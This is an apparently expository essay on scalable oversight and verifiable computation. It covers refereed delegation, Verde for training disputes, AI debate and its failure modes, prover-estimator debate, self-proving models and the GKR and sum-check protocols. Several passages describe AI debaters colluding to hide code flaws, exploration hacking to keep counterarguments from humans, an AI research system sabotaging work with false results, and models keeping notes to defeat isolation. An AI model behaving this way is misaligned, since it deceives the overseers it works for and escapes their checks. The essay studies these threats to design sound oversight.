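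The same method works on the verifier's own computation. After an ordinary debate, A can write out the computation the verifier would use to reach its decision, and B can point to an error in it. The verifier then checks only that place. Any debate that a polynomial-time verifier could judge by reading everything can therefore be turned into one that it judges by reading O(log n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems that can be decided by debates of this kind are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed advice string for each input length.

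Their analysis gives the provers unlimited computing power, and they leave open how many bits a verifier needs when the provers are limited. But for a given circuit of polynomial size, A and B only have to evaluate the circuit to follow the honest strategies, so the bound of log s + 3 bits also applies to polynomial-time honest provers.

### Two servers and a referee

Storing a full transcript becomes impractical for very long runs. At one bit per step, the transcript of a run of 2³⁰ steps takes about 130 megabytes, but that of a run of 2⁶⁰ steps takes more than 140 petabytes. Cryptographers had already dealt with this problem in work on cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client who has a weak computer and sends the same job to several servers. If their results differ, the client acts as referee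 and finds out which is right. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest.

Their protocol combines halving with a fixed record. At the midpoint, each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint of its whole memory, instead of the full snapshot. If the two fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half; if they differ, it began in the first. Repeating this for about log T rounds leads the referee to a single step that the servers began in the same state and ended in different ones. The referee then needs only the few memory cells used in that step, and can use the fingerprint to confirm that they belong to the agreed snapshot.

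With the usual 256-bit hashes, 30 rounds between two servers take about 15,000 bits. If the memory holds a million bits, confirming a memory cell takes a chain of about 20 more hashes, or roughly 5,000 bits. The referee in the billion-step example therefore reads tens of thousands of bits, about a thousand times fewer than the verifier in the halving protocol. But the guarantee depends on the cryptographic assumption that no server can find two different snapshots with the same fingerprint.

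This protocol works for any efficiently computable function. Canetti and colleagues also built Quin, a prototype that settles disputes about ordinary Windows programs, and tried it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol for low-depth computations that needs only one round and no cryptographic assumption. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server was sound only against servers with limited computing power.

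Refereed delegation and AI debate with cross-examination are nearly the same protocol. They differ mainly in what counts as a step. Canetti and colleagues use processor instructions as steps, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow questions that only a person can answer.

### Disputes over machine-learning runs

Training a neural network is a natural test for refereed delegation. A training run is a long sequence of steps, each starting from the weights that the previous step produced, and every snapshot of the run is large. For a model with eight billion parameters stored at four bytes each, the weights take 32 gigabytes and the state of a common optimiser takes another 64. In the plain halving protocol, the verifier would have to read about 100 gigabytes in every round.

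*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training runs. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, along with the initial weights, the training data and all the settings. If their results differ, a referee settles the dispute in two phases.

The referee first looks for the training step at which the providers diverged. Taking a fingerprint after every step would be slow, because one fingerprint of the eight-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds. Each provider therefore saves only N checkpoints during the run and sends their fingerprints. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the two providers' fingerprints differ, and the providers rerun the stretch leading up to it with N more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until the stretch is a single training step. In total, they rerun a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + … of the training.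 With N = 20 this is less than 6%, and the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With N = 100 it falls to about 1%, but the storage grows to a few terabytes.

One training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee. In the second phase, the providers break the step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send fingerprints of every operation with its inputs and outputs. The referee checks that these agree with the first phase's fingerprint of the whole step, so a provider can't change its account between phases. The referee then looks at the first operation on which the providers differ.

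The referee often doesn't have to calculate anything. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation that both accept. It runs the operation itself only when they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to rerun the training step.

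All of this assumes that two honest providers get results identical to the last bit, and on ordinary hardware they often don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore disagree, and the referee would have to rule against one of them. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the operations on every processor. This gives up some parallel processing, which causes most of the measured overhead. They compared RepOps with the standard software on several Nvidia processors.

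| Model | Processor | Extra time, running the model | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

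At least two providers have to do the whole job, which at least doubles the computation before RepOps adds its own overhead. Training the one-billion-parameter model twice with RepOps would take about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run on the A100, and about 9.5 times on the smaller T4. That is a lot of computing for a routine check, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof from a single provider would take 10,000 times the original computation or more.

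These measurements come from models small enough to fit on one processor. RepOps also worked only with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers commonly use lower precision to save memory and time. Large training runs spread the work over many processors, and the order in which the processors combine their results would also have to be fixed, which the paper leaves to future work. Gensyn, the company where most of the team worked, already uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, a product for verifying evaluations, according to its *Verde Verification System In Production*.

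Verde can establish that a provider ran the specified training program correctly, but not that the program was a good one or that the resulting model is safe. Its guarantee also depends on at least one provider being honest. If two providers return different wrong results, the referee will reject one and accept the other. If they return the same wrong result, because they colluded or both rely on the same faulty data centre, there is no dispute, so the referee does not check the result.

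## What is lost when the rival cannot be relied on?

Without a reliable rival, a debate loses its soundness completely. In the transcript protocol, the verifier checks only the step that B names. If B names no step, or names a correct one, the verifier finds nothing wrong and A wins, even if A's transcript ends with an obviously false sum such as 12 + 6 = 19. Repeating the debate doesn't help, unlike repeating a single-prover proof, because the same thing happens every time. The verifier also can't replace B by checking steps at random, since it would almost certainly miss a single false entry in a long transcript.

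A debate can meet the definition of soundness even if B cannot be relied on. The definition requires that some strategy for B defeat every false claim by A, but it does not require the actual B to follow that strategy.

A can fail in the same way. If the question is whether a piece of code has a security flaw, A's role is to argue that it does. If A keeps quiet about a flaw, the flawed code is accepted. Rephrasing the question as "Is this code safe?" only makes B responsible for pointing out the flaw, so whichever debater opposes the dangerous answer has to be reliable.

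A developer could add more rivals. Only one of them needs to find a flaw, because the verifier can check every step that any rival names, and a correct transcript will pass every check. If each rival misses a flaw 10% of the time and their failures are independent, ten rivals will all miss it about once in ten billion debates. If they are ten copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may still all miss it 10% of the time.

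### Shared errors, collusion and unequal ability

Debaters are likely to share blind spots because the usual plan is to train them by self-play, with one model arguing both sides. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a study is sound. Debater A cites the study and debater B doesn't challenge it, although a human would have spotted the problem if asked. In a single-prover proof, the verifier checks the claims without relying on a rival to object, and an honest mistake fails the same checks as a lie.

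Two debaters that care only about the current reward have no motive to collude, because debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. But a model may come out of training with other aims. If both copies want the company to adopt a piece of code, both benefit when B keeps quiet about the code's flaws, and they don't need a secret signal to do this.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues also object that debate requires two models of equal ability. This overstates the requirement when the transcript is explicit, because A gains nothing from extra ability once B can run the computation. If B can't run it, the guarantee fails quickly. For example, if B has time to check only a random tenth of the steps, it misses a single false entry nine times in ten.

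### Copies that share notes

Cross-examination also requires that the copies of a debater can't communicate. If one copy of A can record in a shared file which question it received, the next copy can read it and adapt its answer. The answers then no longer form a fixed transcript, so even an honest B may have no single false step to point to.

A developer that can enforce this isolation doesn't need the rival. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the developer's control of the machine that runs the model. The model fixes a long encoded proof without sending it, and the verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state. Before each question, the verifier restores the snapshot, then asks for one symbol of the proof. The model has no record of the other questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. As with the encoding in the PCP theorem,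 a few symbols are enough to detect an error.

This protocol is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power. It doesn't require the computation to use little memory, because the space bound applies only to a prover that stores the whole exchange. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The verifier's work is near-linear in the length of the input and output, but only after a one-time pass over the circuit that takes about as much work as running it. This pass is worthwhile if the verifier will use the same circuit on many inputs, and unnecessary if the circuit has a short description. For computations that query an oracle, the output must also stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

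Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a majority vote among up to 67 million guesses about a handwritten digit, each made by a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels. At the largest size, the verifier queried the classifier about 80 times and took 12% as long as counting all the votes directly, while the prover took about 59 times as long as a direct count. The test shows that the software works, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling about 80 votes would have given the answer without a prover.

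Restoring a snapshot is also assumed to use no resources, but a real model's state would have to be copied each time. The protocol is no longer sound if the model can keep notes anywhere outside the snapshot. A developer can probably prevent this for a model that only answers questions, but it is much harder to prevent for an agent that writes files, sends messages or uses the web.

### Does training supply the rival?

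Chen and colleagues argue for single-prover checking because debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They worry most about truthfulness, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Single-prover checking needs none of these assumptions, but the protocols they propose can check only some kinds of computation.

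Proponents of debate reply that training supplies the rival. If A lies and B exposes the lie, B gets the reward, so training teaches B to look for flaws and A to avoid them. On this view, a developer can start with a model that isn't truthful. But the developer has to know that training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system does AI research inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the work by reporting false results. One copy answers staff questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper,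 after which the developers reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has come close to the best play for both sides.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

A model could defeat the first claim by exploration hacking, which means avoiding a successful strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. B might never try a good counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from humans, and would then look the same as a B with no objection to make. Buhl and colleagues suggest training B further while keeping A fixed. If A's reward hardly falls, A was probably already playing well. But this test is of little use if B is the one avoiding good counterarguments.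 They also suggest using the best of many answers from a weaker, trusted model to estimate what the stronger model should have found. They say nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees of this kind, and that a strong safety case is not currently possible.

The second claim requires human judges who usually reward correct answers. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. This benefit had not appeared when debaters and judges had much the same information, which is closer to the situation of an overseer who can see all the data but can't analyse it.

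Even a complete safety case would give a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, because it would only limit the share of wrong answers, whereas a sound interactive proof is unlikely to accept any particular false answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore choose a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. A company can tolerate a 1% error rate in routine experiments, but not a 1% chance of error in a single decision that it can't reverse.

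### A flaw that neither side can find

Even if training succeeds and B is honest and as able as A, B can lose when A's argument contains a flaw that neither can find in a reasonable time. Such an argument is called an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments with people.

If A writes out every step, B can check them all without having to choose one, but the full transcript may be impossibly long. A model might reach an answer in a million steps, each of which would take another million steps to spell out in terms a human can judge. The full transcript would then have 10¹² steps. In a recursive debate, A writes out its own million steps, B picks one, and A spells out only that one, for a total of two million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this saving and explains that it can fail because B has to know which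 step to pick.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Let x be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes, and suppose A claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x has factors without finding them. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor x to know which, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard. So B guesses an interval, A divides it into ten smaller ones, and after about 600 rounds they reach a single number. The chance that this number is one of the two factors is about 2 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

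B can't win just by insisting that A's argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about any correct argument. A can make the same ten claims whether or not x is prime, and a judge who sees only the debate can't tell which is the case.

Even if A could efficiently prove that each step of its reasoning was valid, it could still reach a false conclusion. The inference from the ten claims to the conclusion is valid, since x is prime if no interval contains a factor, but at least one of the claims is false. A would have to prove the claims too, and claims of this kind can't all have doubly efficient proofs unless factoring is easy. If they did, a program that ran both the prover and the verifier could test each interval, keep one that contained a factor, divide it into ten and repeat. It would factor x after about 6,000 tests.

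In other arguments, every step may have a proof that is quick to check, but there may be too many steps. If the verifier needs a thousandth of a second for each, checking 10¹² of them takes about 32 years. A single proof of the whole computation would avoid this, but the honest prover would have to carry out all 10¹² steps, which is the work that recursion was meant to save. An overseer who accepts only proved claims is at least safe from A's argument about x, but has to reject true claims that the model can't prove.

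*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for B to test whether A is bluffing. B multiplies two primes of its own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of A. If the copy falsely claims that an interval contains no factor, B can expose the lie, because B knows the factors. For this to work in general, B must be able to produce problems whose answers it knows and which A can't distinguish from the original. Some problems don't allow this. With certain puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, for example, producing a random-looking puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

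### Asking the rival for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents the main response to obfuscated arguments, a protocol in which B estimates how likely A's claims are to be true instead of having to find the flaw. A has to show that the estimates are wrong.

1. A answers the question, and B gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
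2. A divides the main claim into q smaller claims. B gives a probability for each combination of true and false among them.
3. A says whether B's estimate for the main claim was too high or too low. If B's new estimates disagree with the old one in that direction, B pays A in proportion to the difference.
4. A picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim. After d levels, a human judges one small claim directly, and B pays for any error in its last estimate that A has correctly called too high or too low.

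Suppose that exactly one of A's ten claims is false and nobody can tell which. B can report that one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with B's view that the main claim is false, and gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. A will probably pick a true claim, in which case B's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If A hides the flaw again at the next level, B's error falls to about one point. A therefore gains almost nothing from a false argument, even though B never finds the flaw.

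A dishonest B could misuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on everything. If ten claims must all be true, a 10% doubt about each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, and an honest A can point only to small errors in the separate estimates. A's argument therefore has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if making each smaller claim wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. When ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10. When a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues had first defined stability in a way that led to an error in their main theorem. They corrected it in July 2026.)

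If an argument isn't stable, A loses even when the argument is true, which is a safer error than letting A win with a false one. But requiring stability excludes many arguments. A mathematical proof can depend on every line, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a proof-checking program and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that most real computations contain at least one unstable step. For example, if a model begins by restating the question and misreads it, all the evidence it then collects is irrelevant.

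The protocol can also be resource-intensive. An argument with six levels (d = 6) and ten claims at each division has a million small claims at the bottom. If ρ is 2, as when ten pieces of evidence all agree and the majority decides, an honest A earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, or 1/128, which is a usable training signal. In an ordinary recursive debate, a B that guessed at random would find a single flaw once in a million debates.

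The difficulty is B's workload, because the theorem allows B a circuit of size proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where η is the extra reward that a dishonest A can still collect. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers in this example, η has to be about a hundredth of 1/128. Ignoring constant factors, the formula then gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations for each symbol of the input, and any of them may involve running A. Checking all the million small claims would take far less computation. With these values, the bound is lower than the computation needed for a full check only for arguments dozens of levels deep. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained B might need much less, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

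The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build B. It constructs B by repeatedly correcting B's estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a small enough B exists, but training would have to find it. UK AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable in general, and asks for natural assumptions that would remove it.

Prover-estimator debate still depends on the rival, B, though B's task is easier. If B calls every claim certain, a lying A gets its full opening reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using A's average reward to judge whether training has worked, but this is reliable only if B is playing close to its best. They recommend updating B several times for each update to A.

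### Models that learn to prove their answers

Developers can also train a single model to convince a fixed verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls this a self-proving model. The model gives an answer, then responds to the verifier's questions about it. The verifier is an ordinary program that has been proved sound, meaning that it rejects a wrong answer to any question with high probability, whichever model gives it. Training affects only how often the model convinces the verifier. If the verifier accepts 95% of the model's answers and has at most a 1% chance of accepting a wrong one, at least 94% of the answers are correct. The user also learns which answers passed, which an average score doesn't show.

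Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of successful exchanges, or it can receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts. They tested the methods on simple arithmetic. Developers now widely use a version of the second, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Both methods require an existing proof system that suits the problem, and Amit and colleagues do not address which problems have one. Their theory covers every problem in PSPACE, but for problems in P the training is practical and useful only if the problem has a doubly efficient proof. If a problem needs more than near-linear space, no training method can produce a model that reliably proves its answers to a sound near-linear verifier, unless the verifier has an extra capability, such as rewinding.

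In a prover–verifier game, the prover and verifier are both neural networks, and the verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers have mostly used these games to train models to give answers that are easier to check, whereas a verifier checks every answer a self-proving model gives. People don't have to write the proof system for these games by hand, but the networks can't learn a valid one if none exists.

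Even when a valid proof system exists, the game may not lead to it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies the original version of the game, in which the prover sends a single message. It describes a computational problem that has a valid proof system, but for which an equilibrium of the game need not be a valid proof system, or the reverse. The paper designs longer exchanges to avoid this. It also distinguishes between training a verifier to be right on average and training it to be right in the worst case. A verifier with a low average error can still have inputs on which a dishonest prover fools it every time.

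## Is it enough to restrict claims to shallow computations?

One prover is enough for shallow computations. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented the GKR protocol, which lets a verifier that runs in near-linear time check any low-depth computation with a short description, even one with trillions of operations. The protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, so an overseer who accepts only shallow claims doesn't have to trust a rival prover. This restriction still allows some long chains of reasoning, because a model can turn them into shallow claims by writing down its intermediate results. But it excludes many long calculations, and the shallow claim that a model can prove may not be the one the overseer cares about.

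### Why one random path is not enough

GKR improves on the coin-tossing protocol, in which the verifier follows one random path from a circuit's output to its input. In a circuit of depth D, that verifier may have only a 2⁻ᴰ chance of catching a lie.

*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) considers the obvious fix of asking about both inputs of every gate. This catches every lie, but the number of questions doubles at each layer, so the verifier soon has to do as much work as it would to run the circuit.

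In GKR, the verifier instead checks an encoding of each layer. As in the PCP theorem, a single false value in the layer changes many entries of the encoding. The encoding is a polynomial over a finite field F, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. The simplest finite fields are the sets of remainders after division by a prime.

MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) work through a small circuit with arithmetic modulo 17. The circuit takes three inputs, computes x₁ + x₂ and x₂ × x₃, and adds the results. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, the two gates in the middle layer output 1 and 0. Two zeros pad the layer to four values, labeled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial (1 − x)(1 − y) encodes this layer because it equals 1 at the first label and 0 at the other three.

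If the prover claims that the second gate gives 1, the polynomial becomes 1 − x. The two versions of the layer differ in one value out of four, but when x and y range over all 17 values in the field, the two polynomials differ at 256 of 289 points, or 89%. Modulo 101, they differ at 98% of points.

A layer of 2ˢ gates needs a polynomial in s variables, none of which appears to a power higher than one. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most a fraction s/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If the field has about 2¹²⁸ elements, they almost certainly differ at a random point.

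### Checking a sum without adding it up

The verifier can't compute a layer's encoding without running the circuit. The PCP theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the prover has already fixed the whole encoded string. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this hard to guarantee over a network, so in their protocol the prover has to justify each value it states by making a claim about the layer below.

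The tool for this is sum-check, a protocol from the early 1990s that checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 60 variables, the sum has about 10¹⁸ terms, but the verifier evaluates the polynomial at only one point.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) uses the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y modulo 7 as an example. When x and y are each 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 4. A dishonest prover might claim that the sum is 5.

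1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 2x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover sends x + 2 instead, whose values are 2 and 3.
2. The verifier sets x to a random number, say 5. The prover's formula gives 7, which is 0 modulo 7, so the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 0. The true sum is 4.
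3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is y + 5, but the prover needs values that add up to 0, so it sends 5y + 1.
4. The verifier sets y to a random number, say 3. The prover's formula gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The verifier works out f(5, 3) = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. In the first round, x + 2 and 2x + 1 agree only at x = 1. The second pair of formulas also agrees at only one point, so the prover's total chance of escape is 13 in 49, or about 27%. For a polynomial with m variables, each raised to a power of at most d, the chance is at most m × d/|F|. A larger field therefore makes the protocol reliable without repetition.

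### From the output down to the input

To use sum-check on a circuit, the verifier needs to express each layer as a sum over the layer below. Let W be the polynomial for one layer and V the polynomial for the layer below it. Then

W(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c) × (V(b) + V(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × V(b) × V(c)],

where b and c run over all the gate labels in the lower layer. The function add(z, b, c) equals 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for multiplication, and both extend to polynomials in the same way as the layers. If z is the label of a real gate, only one term of the sum is not zero. At a random point z, the sum depends on all the gates in the layer, so a check at one point tests them all together.

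The prover starts by stating the circuit's output, which is a claim about the top layer's polynomial at one point. Sum-check reduces this claim to one evaluation of the expression in brackets, at a random pair of points b and c. The verifier needs V(b) and V(c) for this evaluation but can't calculate them, so the prover states them. The verifier then has two new claims to check about the lower layer.

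GKR merges the two claims into one so that the number of claims doesn't double at every layer. The prover sends a formula for the values of V along the line through b and c. The verifier checks that the formula gives the stated values at b and c, then picks a random point on the line and carries only the value at that point down to the next layer. If either stated value was false, the formula is also false, and it can agree with the true values at no more than s points on the line.

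At the bottom, the prover has made a claim about a value in the encoding of the input. The verifier has the input, so it computes this value itself. Jin points out that this takes the verifier more computation than any other step.

The verifier also has to evaluate add and mult, which describe the circuit's wiring, without reading the whole circuit. Thaler (2017) notes in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* that the verifier can do this in about log S steps for most circuits with a repeated structure, where S is the number of gates. For less regular circuits, the prover can do the calculation and prove the result correct with a second run of GKR, if a program with very little memory can generate the wiring. Nobody knows how to extend this to every circuit that a polynomial-time program can generate.

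If a circuit has no short description, the verifier has to prepare, which it can do by reading the whole circuit before it sees the input and keeping a few numbers for later. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it can use these numbers only once, because reusing them destroys soundness, even with a different input. A trained neural network doesn't need this preparation, despite its billions of unpredictable weights, because a verifier can treat the weights as part of the input. Then only the wiring of the matrix multiplications needs a short description.

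### What the protocol costs

The verifier takes Õ(n) + D·polylog(S) steps, where D is the depth, S is the number of gates, and polylog(S) means a fixed power of log S. The second term is therefore proportional to D but depends on S only through its logarithm. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most a small multiple of D log S/|F|.

At each layer, sum-check takes two rounds for every bit of a gate's label, and the prover sends three field elements per round. Merging adds one round, in which the prover sends a formula with s + 1 coefficients. The table uses these figures to compare two circuits of 2⁴⁰ gates each (about a trillion), assuming a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements and layers of equal width within each circuit.

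| | Depth 100 | Depth 2³⁰ (about a billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in each layer | 11 billion | 1,024 |
| Rounds | 6,900 | 23 billion |
| Field elements from the prover | 24,000 | 76 billion |
| Data from the prover | 380 kilobytes | 1.2 terabytes |
| Chance of accepting a false claim | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

If each round takes a hundredth of a second, the shallow proof takes just over a minute and the deep one about seven years. Cryptographic assumptions can reduce the number of rounds. The deep proof is still extremely reliable, but it saves far less work for the verifier, who must handle 76 billion field elements to check a trillion simple operations. If every layer had only a few gates, checking the proof would take more work than running the circuit.

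GKR still saves memory on deep computations. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every problem in P has a proof with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that needs only logarithmic memory. But that verifier may take longer than the original computation, so the result is of little use to an overseer who is short of time.

The prover's work also matters. In the original construction, it grew roughly as the fourth power of the circuit size for some circuits, or about 10⁴⁸ steps for 2⁴⁰ gates. By Thaler's account, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler later reduced it to about S log S for circuits with S gates and regular wiring, which in this example is 40 times the number of gates, ignoring constant factors.

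### Which AI work is shallow?

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process all the earlier tokens in parallel during each pass.

One forward pass of a transformer is shallow. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a constant-depth circuit can simulate it if the circuit may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and compare the number of ones with a threshold. The depth grows with the number of transformer layers but not with the text length n. A program with very little memory can generate the circuit, as GKR requires. The theorem assumes that the transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than any practical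 system uses. GKR works with two-input gates, and building a threshold gate from those takes about log n layers of gates, so the total depth is logarithmic in n.

For real models, the constant factors are large. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, counting basic operations on numbers of fixed precision. At the longest text each model accepts, one pass has a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest of the four models analysed and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. These figures may also be rising slowly, since *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a closely related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in openly available models.

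Now suppose that a model like the largest Gemma 3 reads a million documents, answers yes or no about each in a single pass, and a program counts the yeses. The passes don't depend on one another, and adding up a million answers takes only 20 more layers. The whole job is therefore less than 12,000 layers deep. (Translating the model's arithmetic into a finite field would add layers, but no more for a million documents than for one.)

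GKR works especially well on jobs like this. Thaler describes a version for computations that apply the same procedure to many separate records and then combine the results. The verifier's preparation takes about as much work as processing one record, however many there are. With enough records, the prover's work is only a constant multiple of the work needed to do the job. The verifier must still read all the documents and the model's weights, but it doesn't have to run the model a million times.

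A million reasoning steps that each depend on the last also take at least a million passes, but these passes have to happen in order. Models do this kind of work in a chain of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a chain of thought as a circuit with one sequential step per token. Each pass adds up to 11,700 layers, so a million tokens make a circuit up to 11.7 billion layers deep. A direct GKR proof for a circuit that deep would take hundreds of billions of rounds.

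### Writing the steps down

A different claim about the same chain of thought is much shallower. Once the model has written the text, the verifier can treat all million tokens as input, and the claim is that each token is the one the model would produce after the tokens before it. Each check uses the earlier tokens without generating them again, so the checks can run in parallel. Combining the million results adds 20 layers, and the depth falls from nearly 12 billion to less than 12,000.

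This only works if the parties fix the model's random choices in advance and agree on exactly how to round the arithmetic, as with the training runs that Arun and colleagues studied. The verifier also has to read the million tokens, but this is little work compared with generating them, because a model with 27 billion parameters does roughly 54 billion operations per token.

Recording intermediate results helps much less with an ordinary program. If each step is a single operation, reading the record of all the steps takes as long as running the program. Recording helps only when each step involves a lot of work and passes on little data.

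Some newer designs pass on more information between steps. Recurrent networks, for example, carry an internal state from one token to the next, so the depth of a computation grows with the length of the text even if the model writes nothing down. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analyses a model that revises text over many passes instead of writing one token at a time. The upper bound on its hidden depth is 608,016 if nobody can interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and 23,571 if people can. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235.

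A GKR proof works whether or not a person can read these intermediate results. The prover only has to record them exactly, though the record may be long. But an overseer who wants to know whether the reasoning makes sense needs something readable.

### Can deep work be rearranged?

Some computations look deep only because of the order of their steps. Adding in pairs makes a long sum shallow, and the same method works for any operation where grouping doesn't affect the result, such as multiplication or finding a maximum.

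There is also a general method for programs with very little memory. A program with s bits of memory has 2ˢ possible snapshots, and a table can record which snapshot leads to which in one step. Squaring this table as a matrix gives the table for two steps. Squaring again gives the table for four, and 30 squarings cover about a billion steps.

With ten bits of memory, the table has about a million entries, and 30 squarings take roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. This is 30 times as many operations as the original run, but the depth falls from a billion to about 330. With 20 bits, the number of multiplications rises to 3 × 10¹⁹, and every further bit multiplies it by eight. An honest prover can't do this for a program that uses even a few hundred bits. (Proofs designed for low-memory computations avoid this exponential cost.)

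At the extreme, a circuit of depth about n can compute any function of n bits by listing the answer for every possible input, but for 100 bits this lookup table has about 10³⁰ entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define a network's depth using only circuits whose size is polynomial in its number of parameters. An overseer needs a similar limit, because otherwise every claim would count as shallow and an honest prover could not defend most of them.

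Theorists believe that some problems in P have no circuit that is both shallow and of polynomial size. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results to maximize its total reward. If they are right, such planning can't in general be rearranged into a shallow computation. A single prover might still be useful for these problems, because the need for low depth comes from GKR and not from the definition of a doubly efficient proof.

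### Is the shallow claim the one that matters?

A GKR proof establishes what a circuit outputs for a given input. If someone built the circuit by a general method, such as adding in pairs or squaring a table, one mathematical proof can show that the method never changes the answer. A replacement circuit made for a particular task needs its own justification.

For example, a scientist might want the result of a climate simulation that covers a century in about 877,000 sequential hourly steps. At a gigabyte per step, a full record would take 877 terabytes. A model could instead offer a neural network that predicts the final temperature in one pass. GKR could prove that the network predicts a rise of 2.4 degrees, but not that the simulation would give the same result. Comparing the network's predictions with the results of other simulations would show how often it is right, but that is weaker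 evidence about this simulation than a proof would be.

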